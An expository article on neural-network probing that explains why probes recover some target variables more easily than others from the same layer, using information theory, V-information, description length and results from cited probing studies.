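# Why probes decode some variables more easily than others from the same neural network layer

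## Probes and the ranking of variables within a layer

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, usually written $h$, and the entries are called activations. A vector may have a few hundred activations or many thousands. Nobody decides in advance what each one stands for, so a person learns very little from looking at the raw numbers.

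To probe a layer, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs a set of inputs through it and stores the layer's activation vector for each input. The researcher then trains a small decoder, called a probe, to predict a known fact about each input from the stored vector alone. This fact, the target variable, might be the part of speech of a word or the position of a robot arm in a picture. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside the training set, the layer carries the variable in a form that the probe can use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces it to work from 2015 on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software.

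Probes recover some variables almost perfectly and others badly from the same vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the reason for this difference as an open problem.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Most probes are linear. For a numerical target such as a position, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = W h + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a constant offset. The activation vector $h$ is given; fitting the probe means choosing $W$ and $b$. Ordinary least squares picks the values that minimise the summed squared error on the training examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$, which keeps the weights small. For a target with classes, the probe computes one number per class in the same way and turns them into probabilities:

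$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b).$$

The softmax function exponentiates the numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The fit minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Both fitting problems are convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local solution that is worse than the best one, and a poor score is unlikely to come from failed optimisation.

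A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a nonlinear stage in between:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Such a probe can follow curved relations that a linear one misses, at the price of convexity. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* is a typical case of how researchers use the pair. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) concerns networks that learn to predict how a simulated scene will change; its ridge probes train on 50,000 activation vectors and face 5,000 others in the test, and an MLP probe with 256 hidden units does the same job. The paper treats a good linear score as a sign of a linear representation and a good MLP score as a sign of an entangled one. The second half of that is too quick. An MLP can imitate a linear probe, so it should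 score well on the easy variables too, and what points to entanglement is a gap between the two scores.

Researchers compute a probe's score on held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to train it. A probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples, which would make its score on them uninformative.

For a variable made up of classes, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. Researchers compare it with the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without the activations. With $K$ equally common classes, chance is $1/K$. If some classes are more common than others, always guessing the most common class does better, and its accuracy, called the majority baseline, equals that class's share of the examples.

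For numbers the usual score is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ are the true values in the test set and $\bar{y}$ is their average. It is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions give 1, and a probe that ignores the activations and always answers with the average gets 0. Worse probes go below zero, as the documentation of a common software routine, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, points out.

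*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces LeWorldModel, a network that learns from video frames to predict what happens next in simple simulated environments. A ridge probe fitted on 80% of 4,000 frames recovered the moving agent's position in the remaining 800 with an $R^2$ of 0.9977. A two-layer MLP did only slightly better, at 0.9994, so position is very nearly a linear function of the activations. The original *LeWorldModel* (2026) paper reports that all three methods it compared struggled with a different variable, the orientation of a block.

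### One state, several scores

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, probed a network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by revising two internal states over 16 steps. The high-level state changes slowly and the low-level state quickly, and each holds a vector of 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle grid. Either state at a given step plays the part of a layer. The linear probes on Sudoku had these accuracies, in per cent:

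| Target variable, for one cell | High-level state, first step | High-level state, last step | Low-level state, first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cell a clue from the original puzzle? | 99.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Which digit does it hold (or none)? | 98.5 | 98.9 | 63.6 |
| Does its digit repeat in the row? | 74.1 | 88.3 | 71.4 |
| Does its digit repeat in the column? | 74.1 | 87.8 | 70.9 |
| Does its digit repeat in the 3 × 3 box? | 74.0 | 87.5 | 70.3 |
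| Is its digit the correct one? | 71.3 | 82.5 | 67.7 |

In the first column, probes on the same state decoded facts about the cell itself with about 99% accuracy and violations of the Sudoku rules with about 74%. The maze version of the network showed a similar spread. Probes on its high-level state at the first step identified walls and free cells without error, and cells on the shortest route with 98.2% accuracy. Their accuracy was only 78.6% on whether the network's own drawn path joined start and goal.

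The probing hierarchy of a layer is the ranking of target variables by how well the same kind of probe recovers them from that layer. The ranking can differ between layers. For example, at the first step, the digit in a cell ranks second in the high-level state but last in the low-level state. How well a probe recovers a variable therefore depends partly on the activations, and an explanation of the ranking has to refer to them.

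The word "hierarchy" has other meanings in related research. Researchers often use it for the order of layers from input to output, or for a tree of concepts, such as one that places mammals under animals. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes to recover depth and distance within such trees. Tree depth could be one of the variables in a probing hierarchy, which ranks variables by how easily probes decode them, but this ranking is separate from the tree itself. The puzzle network is called "hierarchical" because of its two states.

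A high rank also does not show that the network relies on the variable. When Rodrigues and Kang erased the directions their probes had found, performance changed about as much as when they erased random directions.

### Why raw scores do not line up

A probing score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, can't be judged high or low without a comparison. Researchers have compared such scores with majority baselines, probes on randomised versions of the network, and upper bounds such as human performance. Randomised networks are a more demanding comparison than they sound. In one small digit-recognising network, the layers reduced a linear probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training.

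Ranking variables requires scores on a common scale, but accuracy and $R^2$ are on different scales. An accuracy of 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no question is no better than chance, while an $R^2$ of 0.5 means that the probe accounts for half the variance. Researchers can convert a numerical target into classes so that every variable is scored by accuracy, but where they draw the class boundaries then affects the result.

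Even when two variables are both scored by accuracy, comparing them requires accounting for their number of classes. In the low-level state at the first step, probe accuracy is 63.6% for the digit, which has ten possible values (nine digits and blank), and 71.4% for row violations, which have two. If the classes were equally common, guessing would get 10% on the digit and 50% on row violations, so the digit would be decoded much better relative to chance.

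The classes a probe predicts are rarely equally common, and this imbalance can invalidate a ranking of variables by probe accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang don't report majority-class rates with their probe scores, but other figures in the paper allow an estimate. At the end of its run, the network fills about 81.8% of Sudoku cells correctly. A guesser who always answers "correct" would therefore be right about 81.8% of the time, so the probe's 82.5% accuracy at predicting whether a cell is correct is only about 0.7 percentage points above that baseline.

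In the maze results, probe accuracy on whether the network has drawn a valid path rises from 84.6% at the first step to 95.7% at the last, but the variable does not clearly become easier to decode. The share of mazes with a valid path also rises, from 24.7% to about 93%, so the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer rises from 75.3% to about 93%. At both steps, the probe removes a little under 40% of the errors that this guess would make. This estimate is rough because the valid-path rates come from a separate set of 300 mazes and the probe's accuracy at the last step varies by about two points between runs.

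For numerical targets, the corresponding nuisance is the spread of the target in the sample, which sets the denominator of $R^2$. Suppose a probe predicts an object's position with a root-mean-square error of 1 cm. If the positions in the test set have a standard deviation of 10 cm, $R^2$ is 0.99, but if they have a standard deviation of 1.25 cm, the same error gives 0.36. This difference can occur without any change in the activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes the general point that the same $R^2$ can mean different things on different data.

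$R^2$ is unreliable when the target hardly varies, and Rodrigues and Kang marked it as such for several maze variables, including a cell's distance to the start. If the target is constant, the formula divides by zero, and scikit-learn by default returns 1.0 for perfect predictions and 0.0 for any others. A reader could easily mistake that 0.0 for evidence that the layer does not encode the variable.

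One remedy is to divide each variable's error by that of a control probe, which makes errors in metres and radians comparable. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports the error for each physical variable as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets, so 100% means no better than the control. This percentage does not show how much of the remaining error a better decoder could remove.

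*Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues more broadly that decoding probes do not allow a direct comparison of what different features contribute to a representation, and proposes reconstructing the activations from the features instead. Reconstruction measures how much of the activity a variable accounts for, which is different from how easily the variable can be decoded, since a variable may account for very little and still be easy to decode.

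How easily a probe decodes a variable also depends on how the variable is coded. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on game records of Othello, a board game with black and white stones. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the target was whether a stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Either coding can be converted into the other if it is known whose turn it is, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the network had more information about the stones. The definition of a target variable therefore has to include its coding, and Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear representation to name the network, layer, feature and dataset.

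### Information and ease of reading

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear probes to the layers of image classifiers and used each probe to predict the image's category. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe error was 0.99 at the input and 0.94 after the first block of layers. It then fell almost without interruption to 0.31 after the last block.

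At first sight the network seems to be gaining knowledge of the category as it goes. It cannot. If a variable $X$ affects $Z$ only by way of $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the category, $Y$ one layer and $Z$ the next: the later layer can lose information about the category and can never add any. Alain and Bengio concluded that depth buys linear separability, that is, a form in which a linear classifier can tell the categories apart. They illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph warns a person in time. Neuroscientists know the same problem as "decoding from the retina", as *Probing artificial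 neural networks* (2021) notes: a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals, though the retina does not recognise objects.

The ResNet figures need some care because later layers have more channels, which gave their probes more to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of a layer over the whole image. This leaves only three numbers at the input, one per colour, so the error of 0.99 there is unsurprising. The six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels provide better evidence of improvement with depth, since the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across them. This steady improvement doesn't hold everywhere, though. Lee and colleagues report that in language models, probes for sentiment or political perspective often do best in the middle layers.

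Alain and Bengio kept the target fixed and varied the layer, and their target was the very thing that the network had learned to output. They remarked that one could probe for other labels just as well. Doing so in a single layer produces the probing hierarchy, and their distinction carries over to it: a variable may rank low because the layer lacks it, or because the layer holds it in an awkward form. The awkwardness has several possible sources, and the data can mislead as well. The candidate explanations, of which more than one may apply to the same variable, are these:

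- The activations do not determine the variable, so that no decoder could recover it.
- The variable is a complicated function of the activations, beyond the reach of a linear probe.
- The variable has a shape, such as the closed circle of an angle, that no continuous decoder of the required kind can reproduce.
- Activations that share one value of the variable spread out so widely that they mix with those of other values.
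- The variable accounts for so little of the layer's variance that noise or the probe's penalty on large weights swamps it.
- Training pushed the network to make some variables easy to read and gave it no reason to do so for others.
- The dataset distorts the score, for example through lopsided classes or a target that is predictable from something else.

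## Whether the layer contains the information

The simplest reason for a low probe score is that the layer does not contain the variable, either because the input never determined it or because the network discarded it before that layer. In its strongest form, this availability explanation accounts for the whole probing hierarchy. Variables rank high if the activations determine them and low if they don't, and even a more powerful decoder could not change the order.

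A still frame of a ball in the middle of the picture looks the same whether the ball is moving left or right at the same speed. The network's activations depend only on the picture, so they are also the same in both cases, and a probe for direction can do no better than chance. A second frame would show which way the ball is moving.

### Measuring information

Mutual information puts a number on this. Let $T$ be the target variable and $p(t)$ the probability of each of its values. The entropy

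$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

is the uncertainty about $T$, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activation vector $h$, and mutual information is the difference:

$$I(T;h) = H(T) - H(T \mid h).$$

The ball's direction has one bit of uncertainty. Seeing one frame doesn't reduce it, so the mutual information between the direction and what has been seen is zero. Seeing two frames removes the uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit.

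If $x$ is the network's full input, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(T;h) \le I(T;x) \le H(T).$$

The gap between $H(T)$ and $I(T;x)$ is what the input never contained. The gap between $I(T;x)$ and $I(T;h)$ is what the network discarded.

A probe's prediction is a function of $h$, so the same limit applies to it. Fano's inequality converts this limit into a minimum error rate. For example, if a yes-or-no question has equally common answers and the layer contains half a bit of information about the answer, every decoder is wrong at least 11% of the time.

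In theory, a language model may discard almost no information about its input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) considers BERT, a language model that produces one vector for each word in its context, and assumes that no two of these vectors are ever exactly equal. This assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of vectors. If it holds, the vectors determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. For models that read text from left to right, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves, rather than assumes, that different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position.

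If the theorem applies, discarded information cannot explain any part of the ranking at that position. However, even a difference in the tenth decimal place counts as complete information under the theorem, and no ordinary probe could use it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that real activations have finite precision, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says the practical difficulty is computing the inverse efficiently.

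Whether the information is available also depends on the position of the vector being probed. In a left-to-right model, the vector for a word depends only on the text up to and including that word. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but the model has the same vector for it in both, so the vector doesn't contain its part of speech. The part of speech is available in BERT, which uses the words on both sides. In image networks, no position is guaranteed to keep all the information about the picture, since a layer that averages its inputs or sets negative numbers to zero can map many pictures to one vector.

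Rodrigues and Kang probed a Sudoku network for six variables and decoded some far better than others. The input determines all six, because a proper puzzle has only one solution, and the puzzle and the network's fixed weights determine everything the network does. Missing information could therefore explain the differences only if it was lost inside the network. This could happen when a probe reads only one cell's vector. Whether a digit repeats in that cell's row depends on eight other cells, whose digits may not be in the vector.

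### Floors and ceilings

Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so Garg works with $R^2$ instead and places each probe score between two reference points. The ceiling is the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from the full input:

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid x)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance that $T$ still has once $x$ is known, which is also the smallest possible mean squared error. No probe on the activations can beat the ceiling, because the activations are themselves a function of $x$. The floor has the same formula with $o$ in place of $x$, where $o$ is some restricted part of the input. A probe can score below the floor. It has to score above it before the result is evidence that the layer holds anything about $T$ beyond what $o$ gives away. The normalised score is then

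$$U = \frac{R^2_h - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where $R^2_h$ is the probe's own held-out score. The denominator is the headroom.

To set the floor, researchers have to decide what belongs in $o$, and Garg wants them to do this before they look at any probe scores. The ceiling is harder to get. Researchers can calculate it by numerical integration if they know the process that generated the data. Otherwise they have to fit the strongest available decoder to the raw input, and if that decoder misses information, the estimated ceiling is too low and $U$ is too high.

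Three invented targets show what the normalisation does to a ranking:

| Target | Raw $R^2$ | Floor | Ceiling | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

A and B have the same raw score, but most of A's score was obtainable from the restricted input, and B's probe leaves far more of the available variance unexplained. C has the lowest raw score but the highest $U$. A's rank is uncertain because its headroom is only 0.15. If its true ceiling were 0.70, its $U$ would be 0.50, below B's.

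Garg's main experiment uses small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to combine the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. For each study the network receives the reported effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures how noisy the study was. It does not receive the heterogeneity $\tau^2$, the extent to which the true effect differs from study to study. One probe target was $\tau^2$ itself. Another was the logarithm of the total precision,

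$$\log S_1 = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

with the sampling variances alone as the restricted input. Garg then tested the networks on data in which sampling noise, and no longer heterogeneity, made up most of the variance. For the largest network:

| Target and data | Raw $R^2$ | Floor | Ceiling | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log S_1$, original data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
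| $\log S_1$, shifted data | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| $\tau^2$, original data | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| $\tau^2$, shifted data | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Most of the drop in the raw scores under the shift came from the data, since noisier studies contain less information about $\tau^2$ and the ceilings fell about as much as the scores. This is the strongest kind of evidence for the availability explanation because the ceilings are exact. The network may still have contributed to the loss. Its prediction error rose twelvefold, and went from within 3% of an ideal estimator's error to about twice that error. Some of that gap was unavoidable because the ideal estimator had the true $\tau^2$.

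Within one layer, the two targets tie at 0.64 on the original data. On the shifted data, $\log S_1$ does better on raw score, while $\tau^2$ does slightly better on $U$. The differences in $U$ are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the reversal may be chance.

The same experiment shows how much $U$ depends on the ceiling. When Garg used linear decoders for everything, the ceiling for $\log S_1$ on the original data dropped from 0.82 to 0.63, and $U$ rose to 0.95 even though the probe did slightly worse.

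Garg also examines a network for tabular data, fine-tuned to predict the gap between two energy levels of a molecule. Probes recovered the upper level with an $R^2$ of 0.66 and the lower with 0.56. The estimated ceilings were 0.69 and 0.63, so part of the difference arises because the lower level is harder to predict from the input. After normalisation against a floor of simpler molecular properties, the upper level still scored higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.69.

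In these comparisons, the information in the input sets the ceiling, but the layer may contain less of it. A $U$ of 0.7 therefore does not show whether the network discarded the remaining information or the probe could not read it.

Headroom is small if the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, in which case the floor rises, or if the evidence reveals little about that quantity, in which case the ceiling falls. For the latter, Garg proves a bound that connects $R^2$ to mutual information:

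$$\text{ceiling} - \text{floor} \le \frac{M^2\, I(e;Z \mid o)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the hidden quantity, $e$ is the evidence in the input beyond $o$, and $M$ is the most that $T$ can change as $Z$ varies while $o$ stays fixed. Information is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If $T$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12 and $M$ is at most 1, so if the evidence provides 0.01 nats of information, the headroom is at most 0.06.

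### Complete information and a useless readout

Too little information forces a low score. The converse, that plenty of information makes for a high one, is false.

In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) prove that encoding does not imply decodability. They say a representation encodes a variable if the mutual information between them is positive, and a family of readouts decodes the variable if some member of the family gets the error below a set tolerance. Their proof takes a variable $M$ from the standard normal distribution and a representation that consists only of $M^2$. The representation carries information about $M$ because it narrows $M$ down to two values. But those values are equally likely and have opposite signs, so the guess that minimizes mean squared error is always zero. The error then equals the variance of $M$, and $R^2$ is 0.

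The proposition is true, but in this example the information is missing. The layer has lost the sign of $M$, so no decoder can recover it, however powerful. If the target had been the absolute value of $M$, a square root would have recovered it exactly.

The main objection to the availability explanation is that a layer can keep all its information about $T$ and still be hard to decode. Any invertible recoding of the activations preserves that information. By the data-processing inequality, the recoded vector contains no more about $T$ than the original, and because the recoding can be undone, it contains no less. But the recoding can make every readout of a restricted kind fail. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, proves an extreme version of this for a memory made of binary cells and a reader who may look at only a limited number of them.

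The smallest case has one target bit $X$ and a reader with a single look. Toss a fair coin to get a mask bit $R$. Store $R$ in the second cell, and in the first store the parity of $X$ and $R$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| $X$ | $R$ | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose $X$ is also a fair bit. If the first cell contains a 0, $X$ is equally likely to be 0 (the top row) or 1 (the bottom row). A 1 in the first cell also leaves both values of $X$ equally likely. The second cell contains only the coin toss, so it holds no information about $X$ either. Together, the two cells hold one full bit about $X$, because $X$ is 1 exactly when they differ.

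For the general theorem, let the reader have $r$ looks and let there be $N$ independent fair target bits.

1. For each target bit, toss $r$ fair coins and store the results as masks. In one more cell, store the parity of the target bit and all its masks, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The memory has $N(r+1)$ cells.
2. A reader with $r$ looks must miss at least one cell of every block. If the missed cell is the parity cell, the reader has seen only coin tosses. If it is a mask, that unseen coin toss makes the parity cell equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pattern of cells the reader sees is therefore equally probable for every value of the target bits.
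3. Choosing each cell in the light of the previous ones does not help. Any particular sequence of answers from $d$ different cells has probability $2^{-d}$, again whatever the target bits are. The reader's error on each of them is exactly one half.
4. With $r+1$ looks, the reader can take in a whole block. Its overall parity is the target bit, and the error drops to zero.
5. Replace each parity cell by the parity of its whole block. This step is reversible and leaves the total information unchanged, but the target bit now sits in a cell of its own, where one look finds it.

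The theorem limits how many cells a reader may look at, whereas a linear probe uses every activation at once, but the masks also prevent a linear probe from recovering the target bit. Each cell is uncorrelated with the target bit and with the other cells, so the best linear prediction is the target's average and $R^2$ is 0. In the two-cell case, the target is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the cells, which a small MLP would learn easily, so whether the bit is readable depends on the kind of probe.

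Wu also separates the two sources of failure in a single equation. Let $A_r$ be the usable information: for each target bit, take the most that $r$ looks can reveal about it, and add up the results. With $Q$ for the contents of the memory,

$$N - A_r = \big(N - I(X;Q)\big) + \big(I(X;Q) - A_r\big).$$

The first bracket is the information missing from the memory, and the second is the information that the memory contains but the reader cannot extract. In the masked memory, the first is zero and the second is all $N$ bits.

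Wu designed this memory by hand, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce a network that masks a variable with coin tosses. But milder versions do occur, as in the Othello network. The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1 for every square. Garg found that a linear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, while a nonlinear probe on the same layer reached 89%, so the layer contained information that the linear probe missed.

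The information in a layer's activations limits how accurately any decoder can recover a variable. This limit explains why probes decode one variable better than another only to the extent that it differs between the two variables. For example, a single frame contains more information about an object's position than its velocity, so the limit is higher for position. If the activations fully determine both variables, perfect recovery is possible for each, and any difference between their scores has some other cause.

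### Showing that information is absent

A good score proves that the information is there. A bad score proves very little. Pimentel and colleagues make this exact with

$$I(T;h) \ge H(T) - L,$$

where $L$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new data, measured in the same units as the entropy. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a higher one, so they recommend the best-performing probe whatever its size. A failed probe has a loss close to $H(T)$. All it then establishes is that the information is at least about zero, which is true of any layer.

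This problem arose in their own experiments, which estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about part of speech in eleven languages and compared them with vectors that depend only on the word, not its context. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages. Under their uniqueness assumption, BERT's vectors contain all the information in the context-free ones. So in the other six languages, either context added nothing about part of speech or the probe failed to find what it added.

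Too little data can produce the same result. Su and Zhang used linear probes on features of 16-frame video clips to predict how fast simulated drones were approaching or receding. Their best positive correlation on unseen flight patterns was 0.08. They had 176 clips, but these came from only 22 flight patterns, so they estimated that the clips were equivalent to about 31 independent examples. A simulation showed that the true correlation would have to be 0.599 for their test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could easily have missed a correlation of 0.5.

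They also planted artificial signals of known strength. When they added one directly to the probe's inputs, the test detected it at least as often as the simulation predicted. Those inputs were the 512 activations of their image network, compressed to the two directions of greatest variation. A signal planted before the compression went undetected even when its correlation with the target was 0.79, because the compression had removed it.

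It is also unclear whether the video contained the speed. The drones' GPS tracks over the same 16 frames predicted the speed with a correlation of 0.90, but the networks received only pixels. The most direct visual cue, the change in the drone's apparent size, averaged 0.26% over a clip and had a correlation of only 0.08 with the speed.

A failed probe is not enough to show that a layer lacks information about a variable. Sometimes a researcher can establish this from how the data arise, as with the single frame, or with a word whose part of speech depends on text the model has not yet read. If two inputs differ in the variable but produce exactly the same activation vector, no decoder can always be right. To show that the layer contains no information at all about the variable, the researcher would have to show that knowing the activation vector never changes the probabilities of the variable's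 values.

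## How much information a limited decoder can extract

Mutual information measures what a decoder with unlimited computing power could learn from a layer, but no such decoder exists. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which in theory reveal the sender's plans but are useless to anyone who has neither the key nor the computing power to break the cipher. The paper therefore defines information relative to the decoder.

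### V-information

The definition starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder $f$ turns an activation vector into a probability for every value of the target. Without a vector, written $\varnothing$, it returns one fixed set of probabilities. The lowest average loss that the allowed decoders can approach is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](T)\big],$$

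and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity without the vector. V-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h).$$

The information a limited decoder can extract from a vector is how much the vector lowers the best allowed decoder's average loss, in bits per example. It can't be negative, because the definition requires that decoders be allowed to ignore the vector.

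If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, its best decoder outputs the true probabilities of $T$ given $h$. The loss of this decoder is the conditional entropy $H(T \mid h)$, and the best loss without the vector is $H(T)$. V-information, the difference between these two losses, then equals mutual information.

With linear decoders, V-information turns into familiar probe scores. For a numerical target, let each decoder predict a normal distribution with variance 1/2, centred on a linear function of the activations. The loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, so

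$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(T),$$

where $R^2$ is the score of the best linear probe. For a target with classes, V-information is $H(T)$ minus the lowest loss of any linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues use the same subtraction, but for them the result is only a lower bound on the mutual information. For Xu and colleagues it is the quantity to be measured.

Processing can raise V-information. In the two-cell memory described earlier, where the target bit is 1 exactly when the cells differ, the linear V-information is zero. Replacing the first cell with the parity of both raises it to one bit, although the mutual information stays the same. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which assumes a decoder that could compute the parity itself. V-information can rise from one network layer to the next in the same way, which fits Alain and Bengio's finding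 that probe error falls in deeper layers.

When comparing targets, it matters how much access to the vector reduces the prediction loss, not just how low the loss is. Take a discrete version of an example in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025). Let $X$ be a random whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and the other equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe on $X$ predicts the first target perfectly and makes many errors on the second. But $X$ contains no information about the first target, which is just as easy to predict without $X$, and 1.66 bits about the second.

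The subtraction can also use a baseline other than an empty input. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline $B$, such as context-free word vectors, and another on $B$ together with the layer. The second probe's improvement over the first estimates what the layer adds to $B$. Comparing a probe on $B$ alone with a probe on the layer alone can hide this addition, because a layer may gain context while losing some of the word's identity. Garg notes that floors play a similar role, except that the researcher chooses what information the floor contains to suit the question.

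Xu and colleagues prove that V-information estimates improve as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how complex $\mathcal{V}$ is. The guarantee is loose, though. If the activations, the target and the probe's weights all have length at most 1, the V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats, but their formula for linear decoders still allows an error of about 0.32 nats with 10,000 examples, at 90% confidence.

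### Counting the cost of learning

V-information measures what the best decoder in the family can extract, however many examples it would take to find that decoder. Two targets can therefore have the same V-information even if a probe learns one from a hundred examples and needs a million for the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for the number of examples needed. They imagine that Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover the labels.

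Their online code works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe architecture, a random seed and a training procedure. They divide the $n$ examples into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. With $K$ classes, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train a probe on that block. They get identical weights, so Alice never has to send any.
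4. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's probabilities. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
5. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice sends the next block.

The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

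where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time.

The following invented example has two yes-or-no targets and 800 labels:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, target A | Bits per label, target B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
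| 201–400 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 180 | 330 |

The probes do equally well on the last block, so a researcher who looked only at the final score would call the targets equally easy. B's code is almost twice as long because its probe took longer to learn.

Voita and Titov showed that probe accuracy can be misleading, using ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector based on its context. They compared part-of-speech tags with a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag. From ELMo's context-free bottom layer, the probe predicted the random tags with 96.3% accuracy and the real ones with only 93.7%. But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. The probe could memorise a random tag for each word, but this took more examples than learning the regularities in the real tags. For eight of ten probe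 designs, accuracy wrongly ranked the random tags as easier to extract, while description length ranked the real tags as easier for all ten.

A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes neurons that don't shorten the total code. On the same layer, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags. Counting the bits for the weights separately from the bits for the labels helps distinguish two causes of a long code, a complicated rule and noisy labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly divides information, for any observer with limited computing time, into "epiplexity", the structure the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

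Description length can also change the probing hierarchy. Voita and Titov used the same probe design for seven targets on ELMo's first contextual layer. The table gives their accuracies and online codes, with each code divided by the number of training labels:

| Target | Classes | Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Bits per label | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 2,070,382 | 97.8 | 0.09 | 58.8 |
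| Named entity type | 18 | 128,738 | 95.0 | 0.21 | 19.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 49 | 203,919 | 94.0 | 0.36 | 15.1 |
| Do two phrases refer to the same thing? | 2 | 207,830 | 92.9 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Semantic role | 66 | 598,983 | 91.9 | 0.35 | 16.7 |
| Phrase type | 30 | 1,851,590 | 86.4 | 0.31 | 15.6 |
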